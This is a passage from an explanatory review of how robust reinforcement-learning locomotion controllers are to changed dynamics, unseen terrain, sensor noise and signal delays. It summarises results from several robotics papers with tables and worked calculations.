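| H1 | mass × 1.15 | 1.06 | 298 |
| H1 | friction × 1.3 | 1.06 | 465 |
| Go1 | mass × 1.15 | 1.00 | 1,950 |
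| Go1 | friction × 2.1 | 0.93 | 4,500 |
| Go1 | motor strength × 0.76 | 0.43 | 4,500 |

Cassie and the H1 ended within 6% of their normal reward or slightly above it. The Go1 also carried 15% more mass with no lasting drop in reward, even though its policy set torques directly, so direct torque control doesn't always make a policy brittle. Rewards above normal are weak evidence that extra mass or friction helps, since Cassie's total return in the mass test had a standard deviation of 12% of its mean.

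The changes caused temporary losses. When friction rose, Cassie needed 2,800 steps to regain half of what it lost. The Go1 typically had not regained half by the end of the episode, so its value of 4,500 is the number of steps that remained. The lasting loss was only 7% with higher friction but 57% with weaker motors.

These results contradict any general claim that standard policies fail under small changes. They are less informative about how often such failures occur, because Jayasinghe and colleagues deliberately tested only changes under which the original policy remains stable. Their method makes small corrections to an existing policy, so it needs one that already keeps the robot upright.

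The friction tests also leave out the more dangerous change for legged robots, which is lower friction. The paper tests all three legged robots in the table with higher friction, which makes slipping less likely. The only robot it tests with lower friction has wheels. *ControlHarbor* includes a 30% reduction in friction, which may be one reason its results look worse. It also counts falls, while the table above reports reward.

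The mass and motor tests also differ in severity. By the equation of motion, reducing motor strength to 0.76 times its normal value is equivalent to making the whole robot 32% heavier. The mass test added 15%, so the motor test was about twice as severe, assuming the added mass was spread over the whole body. This explains at least some of the difference on the Go1. By the same conversion, the 20% weaker motors in *ControlHarbor* are a harsher change than its 20% heavier torso.

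### Changes of several times the normal value

A failure at ten times the normal friction helps find where a policy's performance breaks down, but it doesn't necessarily mean the policy is brittle. The gait it learned may be impossible at that friction, and a real robot may never encounter such a floor.

Yoshimura and Tanaka (2026), in *Online Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Echo State Networks for Non-Stationary Dynamics*, trained SAC on HalfCheetah with normal friction, then multiplied the friction by up to 10 at step 500 of each test episode. The total return understates the loss in performance because it includes the steps before the change. The last column of the table estimates the return after the change by subtracting half of the normal return from the total, assuming the standard episode of 1,000 steps.

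| Friction after step 500 | Return for the whole episode | Estimated return after the change |
|---|---|---|
| normal | 6,540 | 3,270 |
| × 4 | 5,358 | 2,090 |
| × 7 | 3,396 | 130 |
| × 10 | 3,054 | −220 |

At seven times the normal friction, the policy gets almost no reward after the change. Its total return is still half of normal because it collects nearly all of that before the change. At ten times the normal friction, its return after the change is probably negative, which is possible because HalfCheetah penalizes motor effort and has no alive bonus.

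The cheetah's body can still run at seven times normal friction. Yoshimura and Tanaka gave another SAC policy next-state predictions from a small network that kept learning during the test. This policy scored 5,046 at normal friction and 5,022 at seven times normal friction. At ten times normal friction, its score fell to 3,777 despite the continued learning.

However, the standard policy still kept about 64% of its normal reward when friction quadrupled, a much larger change than those that toppled the TD3 hopper. This test is easier for HalfCheetah because it has two legs on the ground and its episodes never end early. It loses some speed when it stumbles, whereas a fall ends the hopper's episode.

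Which method performs better can also depend on the size of the change. *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares SAC with a version that also rewards predictable, repetitive movement. The tests scaled the mass of simulated bodies to between 0.25 and 1.75 times normal in eight control tasks, most of them involving standing or locomotion. The modified version had the higher average score when the change in mass was small, but the paper doesn't claim the same advantage for large changes.

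A lead over SAC also doesn't show how much SAC's performance dropped. *DR-SAC* (2025) changes the stiffness and damping of HalfCheetah's joints and compares SAC with a version designed for uncertain dynamics. When the stiffness of the front leg changes by 80%, that version scores up to 10% higher than SAC. With a 10% lead, both policies could be running nearly as well as before or much more slowly.

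## Do learned gaits carry over to unseen terrain?

Uneven ground changes where and when each foot lands, so the gait has to change from one step to the next. Policies trained on many kinds of terrain can cross some new kinds, but less reliably. In one 2026 test, a simulated four-legged robot completed 92% of runs on the kinds of terrain used in training, 67% on new kinds, and 38% on courses that joined two new kinds.

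### How simulators build terrain

Much simulated ground is a height field, a grid that stores one height for each point. A program can make a rough floor by choosing the heights at random. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills*, covered a 6.4 by 6.4 m square with 4,096 blocks, each 10 cm wide and up to 3 cm high. A program can also calculate heights that form slopes, stairs, gaps and stepping stones. A height field can't represent a table that the robot could walk under, because the floor and the tabletop would need different heights at the same point. For such shapes, and for realistic rubble, designers use a mesh, a surface made of many small triangles.

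Each terrain type has settings that make it easier or harder. The table gives some of the ranges used to train the four-legged ANYmal-D in *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding* (Zhang, Klemm and colleagues, 2026).

| Terrain | Setting | Easiest | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough ground | random height | 0 | ±0.2 m |
| Stairs | slope | 5° | 45° |
| Pit to climb out of | depth | 0.1 m | 1.0 m |
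| Gap | width | 0.1 m | 1.1 m |
| Parallel beams | beam width | 0.4 m | 0.16 m |
| Single beam | beam width | 0.9 m | 0.18 m |

Designers also decide how often each terrain type occurs in training. *TAGA* (2026) trains a humanoid on stepping stones 30% of the time because they require the most careful choice of footholds. Upward stairs, downward stairs, upward slopes and downward slopes get 5% each, which leaves about 17% each for gaps, boxes and platforms.

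A robot trained on stepping stones with a solid floor just below them can learn to ignore the stones and walk on the floor. Zhang and colleagues put a solid floor under half of their sparse terrains and, under the other half, a floor that appears in the policy's terrain map but can't support a foot.

Simulating soft ground requires modeling how it responds to the foot as well as its shape. The simplest model is a damped spring that pushes back harder the deeper the foot sinks, but real mud also sticks and loose earth crumbles. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) considered the simulators of the time severely limited in this respect and trained their robot only on rigid ground.

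### What "held out" can mean

A tester can hold out new random draws of a familiar terrain type, harder settings of that type, or a type that never occurred in training.

New draws of familiar terrain types are the weakest test. They can expose a policy that has memorized individual courses, but a policy with one fixed routine for stairs and another for gaps would still pass. Training covers the familiar types densely. In *ViSiR-Parkour*, Wang, Pashangpour and colleagues (2026) ran 8,192 simulated robots for 9,600 simulated seconds each, in episodes of at most 15 seconds. With more than 5 million episodes, a new flight of stairs with ordinary dimensions will closely resemble many that the policy has already climbed. Some training scores already come from new draws. In *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, Heess, TB and colleagues (2017) generated a new obstacle course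 for every training episode.

Testing on harder terrain than in training shows whether the policy has any margin. In *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion* (2026), a robot bounds over a 0.55 m wall, 10% higher than any in training, and gallops over 0.4 m stairs, 60% higher than in training. A slightly higher wall may only require a stronger version of the same jump. Above some height, the motors are too weak for the jump, so a failure there reveals little about what the policy learned.

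A new type of terrain can require a movement the policy never practised, but how new it is depends on how the designer divides terrain into types. Wang and colleagues count irregular stepping stones as an unseen type, although their training included regular ones. They also keep stacked pallets out of training, while Zhang and colleagues train on a terrain they call pallets. A success rate on "unseen terrain" therefore needs a description of both the training and test terrain.

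A terrain can also stop being a held-out test during a project. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention-Based Map Encoding for Learning Generalized Legged Locomotion*, first trained a humanoid on square stones, pallets, beams and gaps. The robot then coped with five-sided stones, a single column of stones, narrower pallets and several gaps in a row, all new to it. But a second round of training included these terrains, so they are not a held-out test for the finished controller.

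### Terrain curricula and the level a robot reaches

An untrained policy facing a 1 m wall fails every time and learns almost nothing, so most training programs use a curriculum, which raises the difficulty as the policy improves. Heess and colleagues compared courses where the hurdles gradually got higher with courses that mixed high and low hurdles. A two-legged walker learned faster on the graded courses, whether tested on low or high hurdles.

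The common version, which Li, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Scaling Rough Terrain Locomotion with Automatic Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, trace to work by Rudin and colleagues, gives each simulated robot its own level. Details differ, but Wang and colleagues' program runs as follows:

1. Before training, it builds each terrain type at ten levels, from 0 (easiest) to 9.
2. It assigns each robot a terrain type and starts it at level 0. All the robots share one policy.
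3. After each episode, a robot that has travelled far enough moves up one level.
4. A robot that has covered less than a set fraction of the commanded distance moves down one level. Any other robot stays where it is.
5. A robot that succeeds at level 9 restarts at a random level, so the policy keeps practising easier terrain too.

The program also moves robots to the terrain types that cause the most trouble. If $s_k$ is the success rate on type $k$, averaged over the ten levels, its priority is

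$$g_k = \max(0,\; 0.8 - s_k).$$

Suppose the success rates on three terrain types are 90%, 60% and 40%, and their priorities $g_k$ are 0, 0.2 and 0.4. Under the paper's rule, each robot on the first type has a 45% chance of spending its next episode on one of the other two. A robot that switches goes to each of these with probability proportional to $g_k^2$, so it goes to the hardest type 80% of the time.

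Li and colleagues choose tasks by learning progress instead, meaning the change in average reward since the last evaluation. Their rule gives task $k$, a combination of terrain, level and speed, the probability

$$c(k) = \frac{e^{\text{progress}(k)/\beta}}{\sum_j e^{\text{progress}(j)/\beta}},$$

where a small $\beta$ concentrates training on the fastest-improving tasks. The resulting ANYmal-D policy ran at 2.5 m/s on real stairs, slopes and gravel. These were all familiar types, so the result is evidence of speed more than of generalization. When Wang and colleagues tried the rule on their larger set of terrains, it sometimes withdrew robots from a type with a low success rate because progress there had slowed.

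Papers often plot the terrain level that robots reach during training as a measure of ability. Xiao and colleagues, for example, compare their method with a baseline by the highest level each reaches out of nine. The robots practised on the same terrain that determines their level, so this score doesn't measure performance on unseen terrain.

A level is also hard to convert into a success rate. Under the simpler rule in He and colleagues' paper, a robot moves up after a success and down after a failure. If it succeeds with probability $p$, its expected change in level is

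$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1,$$

which is zero at $p = 0.5$. Below the top, a robot therefore hovers around the level at which it fails half the time. The scale differs between papers as well, since each designer decides how high the steps are at level 9.

### From hurdles to mud

In 2017, Heess and colleagues ran an early test of whether training on varied terrain makes a gait more robust in general. They trained a two-legged walker and a four-legged body either on flat ground or on hurdles, then changed the friction, slope or motor strength, or added rubble. Training on hurdles gave "a notable advantage in some cases", though they compared only representative policies. They also tested their humanoid with see-saws and random forces on courses unlike its training terrain, but reported only a qualitative judgement that it was moderately robust.

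Three years later, Lee and colleagues tested a policy in a forest after training it on simulated rigid hills and steps. Their ANYmal robots had no view of the ground and relied on joint sensors and an inertial measurement unit, which senses the body's rotation and acceleration. During training, the curriculum favoured terrain that the current policy could cross 50 to 90% of the time. The table compares the robot's average speed with that of an earlier controller designed by engineers.

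| Ground | Learned policy | Earlier controller |
|---|---|---|
| Moss | 0.45 m/s | 0.20 m/s |
| Mud | 0.34 m/s | 0.20 m/s |
| Dense vegetation | 0.25 m/s | no speed reported |

The learned policy never failed in these trials. The earlier controller fell repeatedly, and its averages include only the time it spent walking successfully, so the speeds understate the difference. The learned policy also controlled two robots through four one-hour missions in an underground robotics competition without a failure.

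Soft and overgrown ground was a new type of terrain for the policy, but its effects on the legs may have resembled those it met in training. A foot that sinks into mud meets resistance later than expected, as it does on a downward step, and a branch stops a swinging leg much as the edge of a stair does. The policy learned to respond to such events without a label for the terrain. When a front foot hit a 16.8 cm step, the robot lifted that foot as high as 22.5 cm on the next swing, compared with less than 14 cm in normal walking.

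### Tests that hold out whole types

Recent tests in simulation give clearer numbers because they control the terrain. Wang and colleagues trained a policy for the four-legged Unitree A2 on 37 terrain types and on courses that combine them. They held out four types for testing: irregular stepping stones, short beams that stick out from alternate sides, stacked pallets with gaps between the boards, and stacked rings with rounded tops. They also held out courses that join two of these types, with a gap or a change in height between them.

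They trained three earlier methods on the same terrain and gave every method 11,400 trials. The table shows the percentage of trials in which the robot completed the course.

| Method | Trained types | Trained types, combined | Unseen types | Unseen types, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme Parkour | 58.2 | 48.5 | 30.3 | 12.1 |
| START | 62.5 | 47.2 | 26.6 | 11.5 |
| Parkour in the Wild | 70.3 | 59.4 | 31.1 | 20.0 |
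| ViSiR-Parkour | 92.4 | 82.2 | 66.9 | 38.3 |

All four methods did much worse on unseen terrain types than on trained ones. START beat Extreme Parkour on single trained types but lost to it on unseen ones. ViSiR-Parkour's lead over Parkour in the Wild grew from 22 percentage points on single trained types to 36 on single unseen types. Part of that lead may come from tuning, because Wang and colleagues adapted the rival methods to this robot themselves, but tuning doesn't explain why all four methods got worse.

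Changing from one terrain to another causes much of the difficulty. ViSiR-Parkour's success rate falls by 10 points when trained terrain types are combined and by 29 points when unseen types are combined. Every trial covers 8 m, so the combined courses are no longer than the others. The extra failures therefore come from the join between terrains, or from having to adjust to a second unfamiliar surface soon after the first.

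Zhang and colleagues tested ANYmal-D on irregular overlapping stones, a course from stones and beams up to a high platform, a parkour course with large obstacles, and a pile of debris. Here too, most failures occurred when the robot had to switch skills, as when it had to slow down on narrow supports and then climb while keeping its hind feet in place. Their controller still crossed the hardest parkour and rubble terrains from Parkour in the Wild, an earlier paper whose controller had needed further training to cross them.

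There is less evidence for two-legged robots. In simulation, the finished controllers from He et al. completed an obstacle course in 100% of trials on both the GR-1 humanoid and the four-legged ANYmal-D, although the course was not in either round of training. The two-legged TRON1 used by Zhang et al. crossed a curved path of loose blocks and a diamond pattern of stepping stones, both new to it. These results come from single courses and demonstrations, and both papers compared methods systematically only on their four-legged robots.

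### Feeling the ground and seeing it

A controller that senses only its own body can't be misled by a bad picture of the terrain. Snow, water and dense plants hide the ground from cameras and laser scanners, but they didn't affect the sensors of Lee and colleagues' robot. But such a robot discovers obstacles by touching them, so it has to walk cautiously, and it will step off a cliff if commanded to. Regular obstacles such as stairs also disturb it. Xiao and colleagues' policy, which can't see the ground either, trained on both stairs and smooth slopes, yet its mean squared error in forward and sideways speed was eight times as large on stairs.

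A robot crossing gaps or stepping stones needs to see the ground, because it may fall the first time it puts a foot in the wrong place. It also needs to remember what it saw, because its hind feet step on ground that has left the cameras' view. When Wang and colleagues removed the part of their network that stores past observations, the success rate fell from 87.3% to 42.3% on trained terrain and from 52.6% to 23.4% on unseen terrain.

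The harm from a wrong terrain map depends on the kind of error. Zhang and colleagues deleted more points from the camera data than in training, or replaced more of them with random ones, and the success rate did not fall. Their map stores an uncertainty estimate for each spot. Missing data raises that estimate, which seems to make the policy more cautious.

Confident errors in the map are worse. A different mapping network was trained only on the terrain used for locomotion, where high platforms mostly had flat ground in front of them. Given a platform behind narrow supports, it filled in a solid floor that wasn't there, and the robot stepped into the gap and fell. The mapping network's failure to generalize caused the fall. An older mapping program left blank areas behind the edge of a box. The policy hadn't been trained with such blanks and failed to climb the box, even with noise-free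 sensors and the robot's exact position.

Camera position matters more on some terrain than on others. Zhang and colleagues' robot still managed most courses with its upper front camera switched off, but it struggled to climb high obstacles.

Wang and colleagues measured how much poor depth images reduced the success rate of the real A2, with five trials on each of 12 courses. One policy was trained on artificially corrupted depth images and tested with the camera's raw depth images. The other was trained on clean depth images and tested with clean depth that a neural network calculated from the two lenses of each camera. The first completed 55.0% of trials and the second 88.3%. Both always succeeded on stairs and balance beams, where a foot can land a few centimetres off in at least one direction. On a single column of stepping stones, the first policy never succeeded and the second succeeded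 in four of five trials.

The results suggest that blind and vision-based controllers can each handle terrain on which the other would fail, but no experiment here tests both versions of the same controller on the same mud, stairs and stepping stones. Zhang and colleagues' controller isn't designed for high grass or snow, and they propose combining it with an earlier kind of vision-based controller that has learned to disregard unreliable images.

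### General skill or a larger set of memorized cases?

Training on varied terrain can produce a general skill but doesn't guarantee one. Zhang and colleagues trained three network designs on identical terrain with full knowledge of the ground. All three did well there, so their training scores didn't predict how much they would differ on four unseen courses. The first, a mixture of experts that blends the outputs of several sub-networks, rarely succeeded on any of them. The second, from earlier work by He and colleagues, uses the robot's posture to pick out the relevant parts of the terrain map. It handled the irregular stones but struggled on the other three courses. The third also uses the overall layout of the terrain and was reliable on all four.

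The way a policy learns has a similar effect. Wang and colleagues first trained a teacher policy with perfect terrain data, then a student that sees only camera images. Students that only imitated the teacher completed 84.0% of trials on trained terrain, compared with 87.3% for students that were also rewarded for their own performance. The gap was about three times as large on unseen terrain, at 42.8% compared with 52.6%.

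Training on more terrain types seems to help on unseen terrain. Wang and colleagues trained three teacher policies for the same length of time on 9, 18 and 37 types, and success on the unseen types rose with each increase. The policy may have learned a more general way to choose footholds, or a larger collection may have been more likely to contain something close to the test terrain.

A sharper test would add only training terrains that differ from the test terrain. If a policy gets better at crossing irregular stones after extra training on stairs, slopes and platforms, the improvement can't come from memorizing stone patterns. Testers could also rearrange familiar pieces of terrain, so that each foothold resembles one from training but the order is new. The failures at transitions suggest that current policies adapt better to new foothold shapes than to new sequences of movements.

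Either test needs a measure of how hard the terrain is, such as the success rate of another policy trained directly on the held-out courses. If that policy completed 95% of Wang and colleagues' combined unseen courses, most of the failures behind the 38.3% success rate would come from unfamiliarity. If it completed only 45%, the courses would be close to the limit of what the robot and the training method can do.

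## What do noisy sensors and delayed signals do to a controller?

Faulty signals from a robot's own sensors and motors can affect every step, even on a flat floor. In simulation, learned controllers lose little return when random noise disturbs their motor commands, and usually more when it disturbs their sensor readings. A short delay that was not present in training can be much worse. On Hopper, delaying commands by 8 to 16 milliseconds reduced the score by about two-thirds.

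Noise makes a signal wrong, while delay makes it late, either on its way from the sensors or on its way to the motors.

### Why 0.1 is a large error for an angle and a small one for a velocity

In most noise tests, the simulator adds a new random error to every reading at every step. The errors follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, so about a third of them are larger than $\sigma$ in magnitude. The simplest test uses the same $\sigma$ for all inputs, although they have different units.

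Suppose a hip joint swings back and forth twice a second, by 0.5 radians (29 degrees) to each side. Its angle and velocity are

$$q(t) = 0.5\,\sin(4\pi t), \qquad \dot q(t) = 2\pi\cos(4\pi t).$$

The table compares noise of 0.1 with how much each signal varies during the swing.

| Signal | Standard deviation of the signal | Noise of 0.1, as a share of this | Noise equal to 10% of this |
|---|---|---|---|
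| Joint angle | 0.35 rad | 28% | 0.035 rad |
| Joint velocity | 4.4 rad/s | 2.3% | 0.44 rad/s |

The same $\sigma$ is more than 12 times as severe for the angle. An error of 0.1 radians in Hopper's torso tilt is half the angle at which the episode ends.

Chen and colleagues therefore test Hopper in two ways. One test uses $\sigma = 0.10$ for every input, and the other scales the noise to each input's own spread $\hat\sigma_i$:

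$$\sigma_i = 0.10\,\hat\sigma_i.$$

Relative noise barely changes an input that hardly varies in a steady gait, such as torso height, however poor the real sensor is. If the tester knows the robot's sensors, it is better to use their measured errors in physical units.

Errors in different inputs can also be correlated. Suppose a robot calculates joint velocity from two successive angle readings taken $\Delta t$ apart. If the angle errors are independent with standard deviation $\sigma$, the velocity error has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma/\Delta t$. With $\sigma$ of only 0.01 radians and readings every 20 milliseconds, that is 0.71 rad/s. A simulator that adds independent noise to angles and velocities doesn't reproduce the correlation between their errors.

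A reported noise level can be ambiguous even when its units are clear. The paper by Gu and colleagues calls its noise parameter a variance in one place and a standard deviation in another. A variance of 0.1 would mean a standard deviation of 0.32, about three times as large as a standard deviation of 0.1.

The effect of noise on motor commands also depends on where it is added. If a policy outputs 1.5 and the simulator limits commands to 1, an error of 0.1 added before the limit does not change the final command.

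The effect of noise also depends on how much the policy uses each input. Yu and colleagues measured how strongly the commands of a simulated four-legged robot responded to each signal. Joint angles, body orientation and the body's linear and angular velocity accounted for about 80% of the total influence. Policies trained instead on joint velocities, torques, foot contacts and two kinds of position data reached only 12% of the normal forward speed when trotting and 6% when bounding. Noise on joint velocities may therefore do little harm, while errors in body velocity, which a real robot has to estimate from its leg movements and accelerometer, deserve more attention.

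### Noise on readings and noise on commands

*Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (You, Wang and Liu, 2025) trained policies for six simulated standing and locomotion tasks without added noise, using 20 seeds per task, then tested them with noise added to either the readings or the commands. The table shows how much of their normal return the SAC policies kept.

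| Standard deviation of noise | Noise on commands | Noise on readings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | not tested | 95.5% |
| 0.04 | not tested | 90.7% |
| 0.05 | 98.8% | not tested |
| 0.10 | 97.6% | 77.7% |
| 0.20 | 93.8% | not tested |
| 0.30 | 89.1% | not tested |

Noise of 0.10 reduced return about nine times as much when added to the sensor readings as when added to the commands. The readings mix metres, radians and velocities, whereas commands in these tasks range from −1 to 1, so this doesn't establish that sensors are nine times as critical.

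Command noise is still likely to be milder than sensor noise. The body's inertia smooths out random torques that change direction from step to step. SAC also varies its commands at random during training, so its policies are trained with similar errors. A sensor error passes through the policy, which can amplify it. If a command changes by 5 units for every radian of tilt, an error of 0.1 radians in the measured tilt shifts the command by 0.5 units.

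Sensor noise lowered the scores of SAC and the paper's own method, which rewards predictable movement, by about the same amount. On a scale where 1 is the best method's score without noise, reading noise of 0.04 lowered the paper's method from about 1 to 0.92 and SAC from about 0.80 to 0.72. Most of the gap between them was therefore present without noise and doesn't reflect a difference in robustness to it.

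Gu and colleagues tested whether training with noise helps. They added noise of 0.1 or 0.15 to the readings or commands of HalfCheetah policies trained with SAC and PPO, a policy gradient method. The noise was present either throughout training or only afterwards. Returns fell as the noise grew, and fell fastest when the policy had trained without it. The results are learning curves from three seeds, so they are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

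### Errors that last longer than one step

Random noise is in one respect an easy kind of sensor error, because the errors soon average out. Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022) compared it with errors of other shapes in *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*. Their main task was balancing a pole on a moving cart, which, like walking, requires keeping an unstable body upright. They trained four kinds of policy without disturbances, then disturbed the readings, the commands or the pole.

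All four policies coped about equally well with random noise in the readings and commands. A two-step error in the readings did little harm, even when it was very large. But when the error repeatedly rose steadily and then dropped or declined, all the policies soon failed to balance the pole.

A lasting error is harmful because the policy acts on it consistently. If the tilt reading is 5 degrees too high for half a second, the policy keeps correcting a tilt that doesn't exist and creates a real one in the other direction. A drifting gyroscope causes this problem, but a test that draws new noise at every step won't reveal it.

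Glossop and colleagues conclude that policies are more robust to disturbed commands than to disturbed readings or dynamics. Their supplementary results for PPO show that the difference between disturbed commands and disturbed dynamics can be large.

| Disturbance | Average error in the cart and pole's state |
|---|---|
| None | 0.215 |
| Random noise on commands, scale 1 N | 0.197 |
| Random noise on commands, scale 3 N | 0.264 |
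| Random taps on the pole, up to 1 N | 20.142 |
| Random taps on the pole, up to 3 N | 25.542 |

However, forces of the same size in newtons are not equally disruptive. The cart weighs ten times as much as the pole, and a 1 N tap roughly equals the pole's weight. The ranking therefore reflects both how hard each disturbance is to counter and what the policies learned. The evidence that sensor readings are a weak point comes mainly from the lasting errors, since random noise on readings did no more harm than random noise on commands.

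Sensors can also fail outright. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) simulated sensors that either froze at their last value or dropped out and sent a default value. Both faults substantially reduced performance on cart-pole and three walking tasks, even though the policies trained with the faults present. Adding inputs that contained only random noise did far less harm. In most of the tasks, the policies learned to ignore these inputs and still reached their best performance.

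### What a delayed policy needs to know

Delay breaks the Markov property that the next state depends only on the current state and action. If commands take effect $k$ steps late, the next state depends on $s_t$ and $a_{t-k}$, not on the new command $a_t$. Two robots in the same pose can then move differently because different commands are already on their way to the motors. A policy that receives only the pose can't distinguish these cases.

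The remedy is to add the last $k$ commands to the policy's input:

$$x_t = (s_t,\; a_{t-k},\; a_{t-k+1},\; \ldots,\; a_{t-1}).$$

At the next step, the motors execute $a_{t-k}$, which produces $s_{t+1}$. The oldest command leaves the list and $a_t$ joins it:

$$x_{t+1} = (s_{t+1},\; a_{t-k+1},\; \ldots,\; a_{t-1},\; a_t).$$

Everything needed to predict $x_{t+1}$ is in $x_t$ and $a_t$, so the Markov property holds again.

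The same list of past commands works for a sensor delay of $k$ steps, with the old reading $s_{t-k}$ in place of $s_t$. From that reading and the commands carried out since, the policy can in principle work out where the body is now. *Variable-Impedance Muscle Coordination under Slow-Rate Control Frequencies and Limited Observation Conditions* (2025) uses the simplest case, giving a hopper controller the state and the action from one step earlier. If both delays occur, the policy needs as many past commands as the two delays have steps in total.

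Restoring the Markov property doesn't recover all the lost performance. If someone pushes the robot after the latest available reading, the past commands contain no information about the push. The derivation also assumes a fixed, known delay. If the delay varies, the policy has to receive its length as an input or infer it by comparing earlier commands with the movements that followed.

### A 50 Hz controller with 40 milliseconds of latency

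A controller that runs at 50 Hz issues a command every 20 milliseconds, so a 40-millisecond latency is a delay of two steps. Suppose the delay is in the motors and someone pushes the robot just before step 10.

| Step | Time | Command the policy chooses | Command the motors execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 ms | $a_{10}$, first response to the push | $a_8$ |
| 11 | 220 ms | $a_{11}$ | $a_9$ |
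| 12 | 240 ms | $a_{12}$ | $a_{10}$ |

For 40 milliseconds after the push, the motors execute commands that the policy computed before it. If the push comes just after a sensor reading, the delay can be up to 20 milliseconds longer because the sensors don't register the push until the next reading.

The hip joint from the earlier example turns at up to 6.3 rad/s, so in 40 milliseconds it can turn 0.25 radians, or 14 degrees. With a straight leg 0.6 m long, that moves the foot 15 cm relative to the hip. If the policy doesn't account for the delay, its command can take effect when the leg is in a clearly different position from the one the command was computed for.

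An error of 0.25 radians is larger than most of the random errors in the noise tests. It is also systematic, because the leg is always further along its path than the policy's input indicates. At two swings per second, the command lags by 29 degrees of the 360-degree swing cycle. A torque meant to brake the leg near the end of its swing can arrive after the leg has turned around and push it the wrong way.

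A robot that has started to fall keeps tilting further during a delay. If we model the robot as a weight on a rigid leg of length $L$, its tilt grows by a factor of about $e^{\tau\sqrt{g/L}}$ during a delay $\tau$. A delay of 40 milliseconds increases the tilt by 14% when $L = 0.9$ m and by 26% when $L = 0.3$ m, so smaller robots have less time to respond.

### Walking robots with late signals

*Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proposed adding delays to existing simulators and measuring how reward changes with the length of the delay. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues ran such tests a year later, with delays of up to 20 steps. They trained two algorithms separately at each delay, with five seeds, so the results measure how well a policy can learn to handle a delay.

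Performance fell as the delay grew, and sensor and actuation delays reduced it by about the same amount. That fits the mathematics, since either kind adds the same time between an event and the response to it. Delaying only the reward signal had little effect until the delay approached 100 steps, except on harder tasks such as humanoid walking.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues made the policies repeat each command for several steps, as a slow computer might. A four-legged walker tolerated this better than a two-legged walker or a cart-pole, although it has more joints to control. The researchers attribute this to the greater natural stability of four legs.

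Tests are harsher when the delay is new to the policy. Chen and colleagues delayed Hopper's commands by 8 or 16 milliseconds. Delay alone cut the scores of the strongest robust methods they compared by about two-thirds. By the toppling formula, the tilt of a body 1 m tall grows by only about 5% in 16 milliseconds, so a controller should still have enough time to balance. The scores more likely fell because the policies had learned movements that left no margin for timing errors.

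*LoComposition* (2026) tested two four-legged gaits with a 20-millisecond delay that was not part of either policy's training. One gait had all four feet off the ground 22 to 26% of the time, while the other always kept at least one foot down.

| Gait | Velocity error without delay | Velocity error with delay |
|---|---|---|
| With flight phases | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| At least one foot down | 0.19 | 0.26 |

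The livelier gait was slightly more accurate without delay and had reached a higher terrain level in training, but it performed worse on the real robot. When a foot lands late from a jump, no other foot is on the ground to share the load, so timing is a plausible explanation for the difference on hardware. However, the two gaits also differed in acceleration and impact force.

Chen and colleagues compared five training methods on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid with command delays of 20 to 80 milliseconds. Two policies earned the highest returns both under other harsh conditions and with an 80-millisecond delay, but they stayed upright for the full 20 seconds in only about a quarter of the delay trials. A method that combined randomized training with a penalty for uncertain safety did well on both return and survival.

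### Remedies and their costs

Adding past commands to the input is the most direct remedy for a fixed delay, but it makes the learning problem larger. The G1 policy in Chen and colleagues' tests normally receives 123 numbers and outputs 37. With a delay of four steps, the input grows to 123 + 4 × 37 = 271 numbers. The policy also has to learn how the queued commands will move the body, and what it learns may be wrong if the robot later carries a heavier load.

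A recurrent policy has a memory that it updates at every step, so it can in principle learn which past signals matter and estimate an unknown delay. *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware* (2026) compared a recurrent policy with one without memory, both trained with a delay of 76 milliseconds. When the joint readings arrived another 320 milliseconds late, the recurrent policy kept its rhythm of 5.3 leg cycles per second and moved the thigh with an amplitude of 0.49 radians. The amplitude of the policy without memory fell to 0.16 radians, and its rhythm became erratic.

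But this test replayed recorded readings, so the commands didn't move a robot and none could fall. At 5.3 leg cycles per second, the added delay lasts 1.7 cycles. A policy that keeps a steady rhythm with readings that old may be relying more on an internal clock than on its sensors. That reliance helps when readings are late, but it could be a weakness when a push requires a change of step.

A controller with memory may still handle delay poorly if it wasn't trained with delay. The strongest online method in Chen and colleagues' Hopper test was recurrent and could use the previous 100 steps. It had trained with altered readings but not with delay, and it lost much of its score when commands came late.

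Many designers therefore vary the delay during training. *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026) draws a delay between 10 and 40 milliseconds for each episode and keeps it constant until the episode ends. *QuadKAN* (2025) does the same for a four-legged robot's body sensors, with separate random delays for its camera. If the delay falls between two steps, the simulator blends the readings on either side:

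$$\tilde{s}_t = (1-\alpha)\,s_{t-k} + \alpha\,s_{t-k-1}.$$

With readings every 20 milliseconds, a delay of 30 milliseconds gives $k = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, so the delayed reading is the average of the readings from one and two steps ago.

Training a policy on varied delays forces it to compromise. A strong correction that balances the robot with a 10-millisecond delay can overshoot with a 40-millisecond delay. A policy that can't tell which delay it has must use a response that is safe for both, and this will often be weaker than the best response for either. The training range also has to include the real robot's delay, or the policy will again have to extrapolate.

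Training with noise has a similar drawback. It reduced the damage in the HalfCheetah tests, but PPO policies trained with noisy readings earned almost no return on Glossop and colleagues' cart-pole. One possible reason is that a policy without memory can't average successive readings to separate the noise from real movement.

A filter can average sensor readings before they reach the policy. Taking the mean of the last $n$ readings reduces independent noise by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, but the output lags a steadily changing signal by $(n-1)/2$ steps. With five readings at 50 Hz, noise of 0.1 radians drops to 0.045 radians, and the lag is two steps, or 40 milliseconds.

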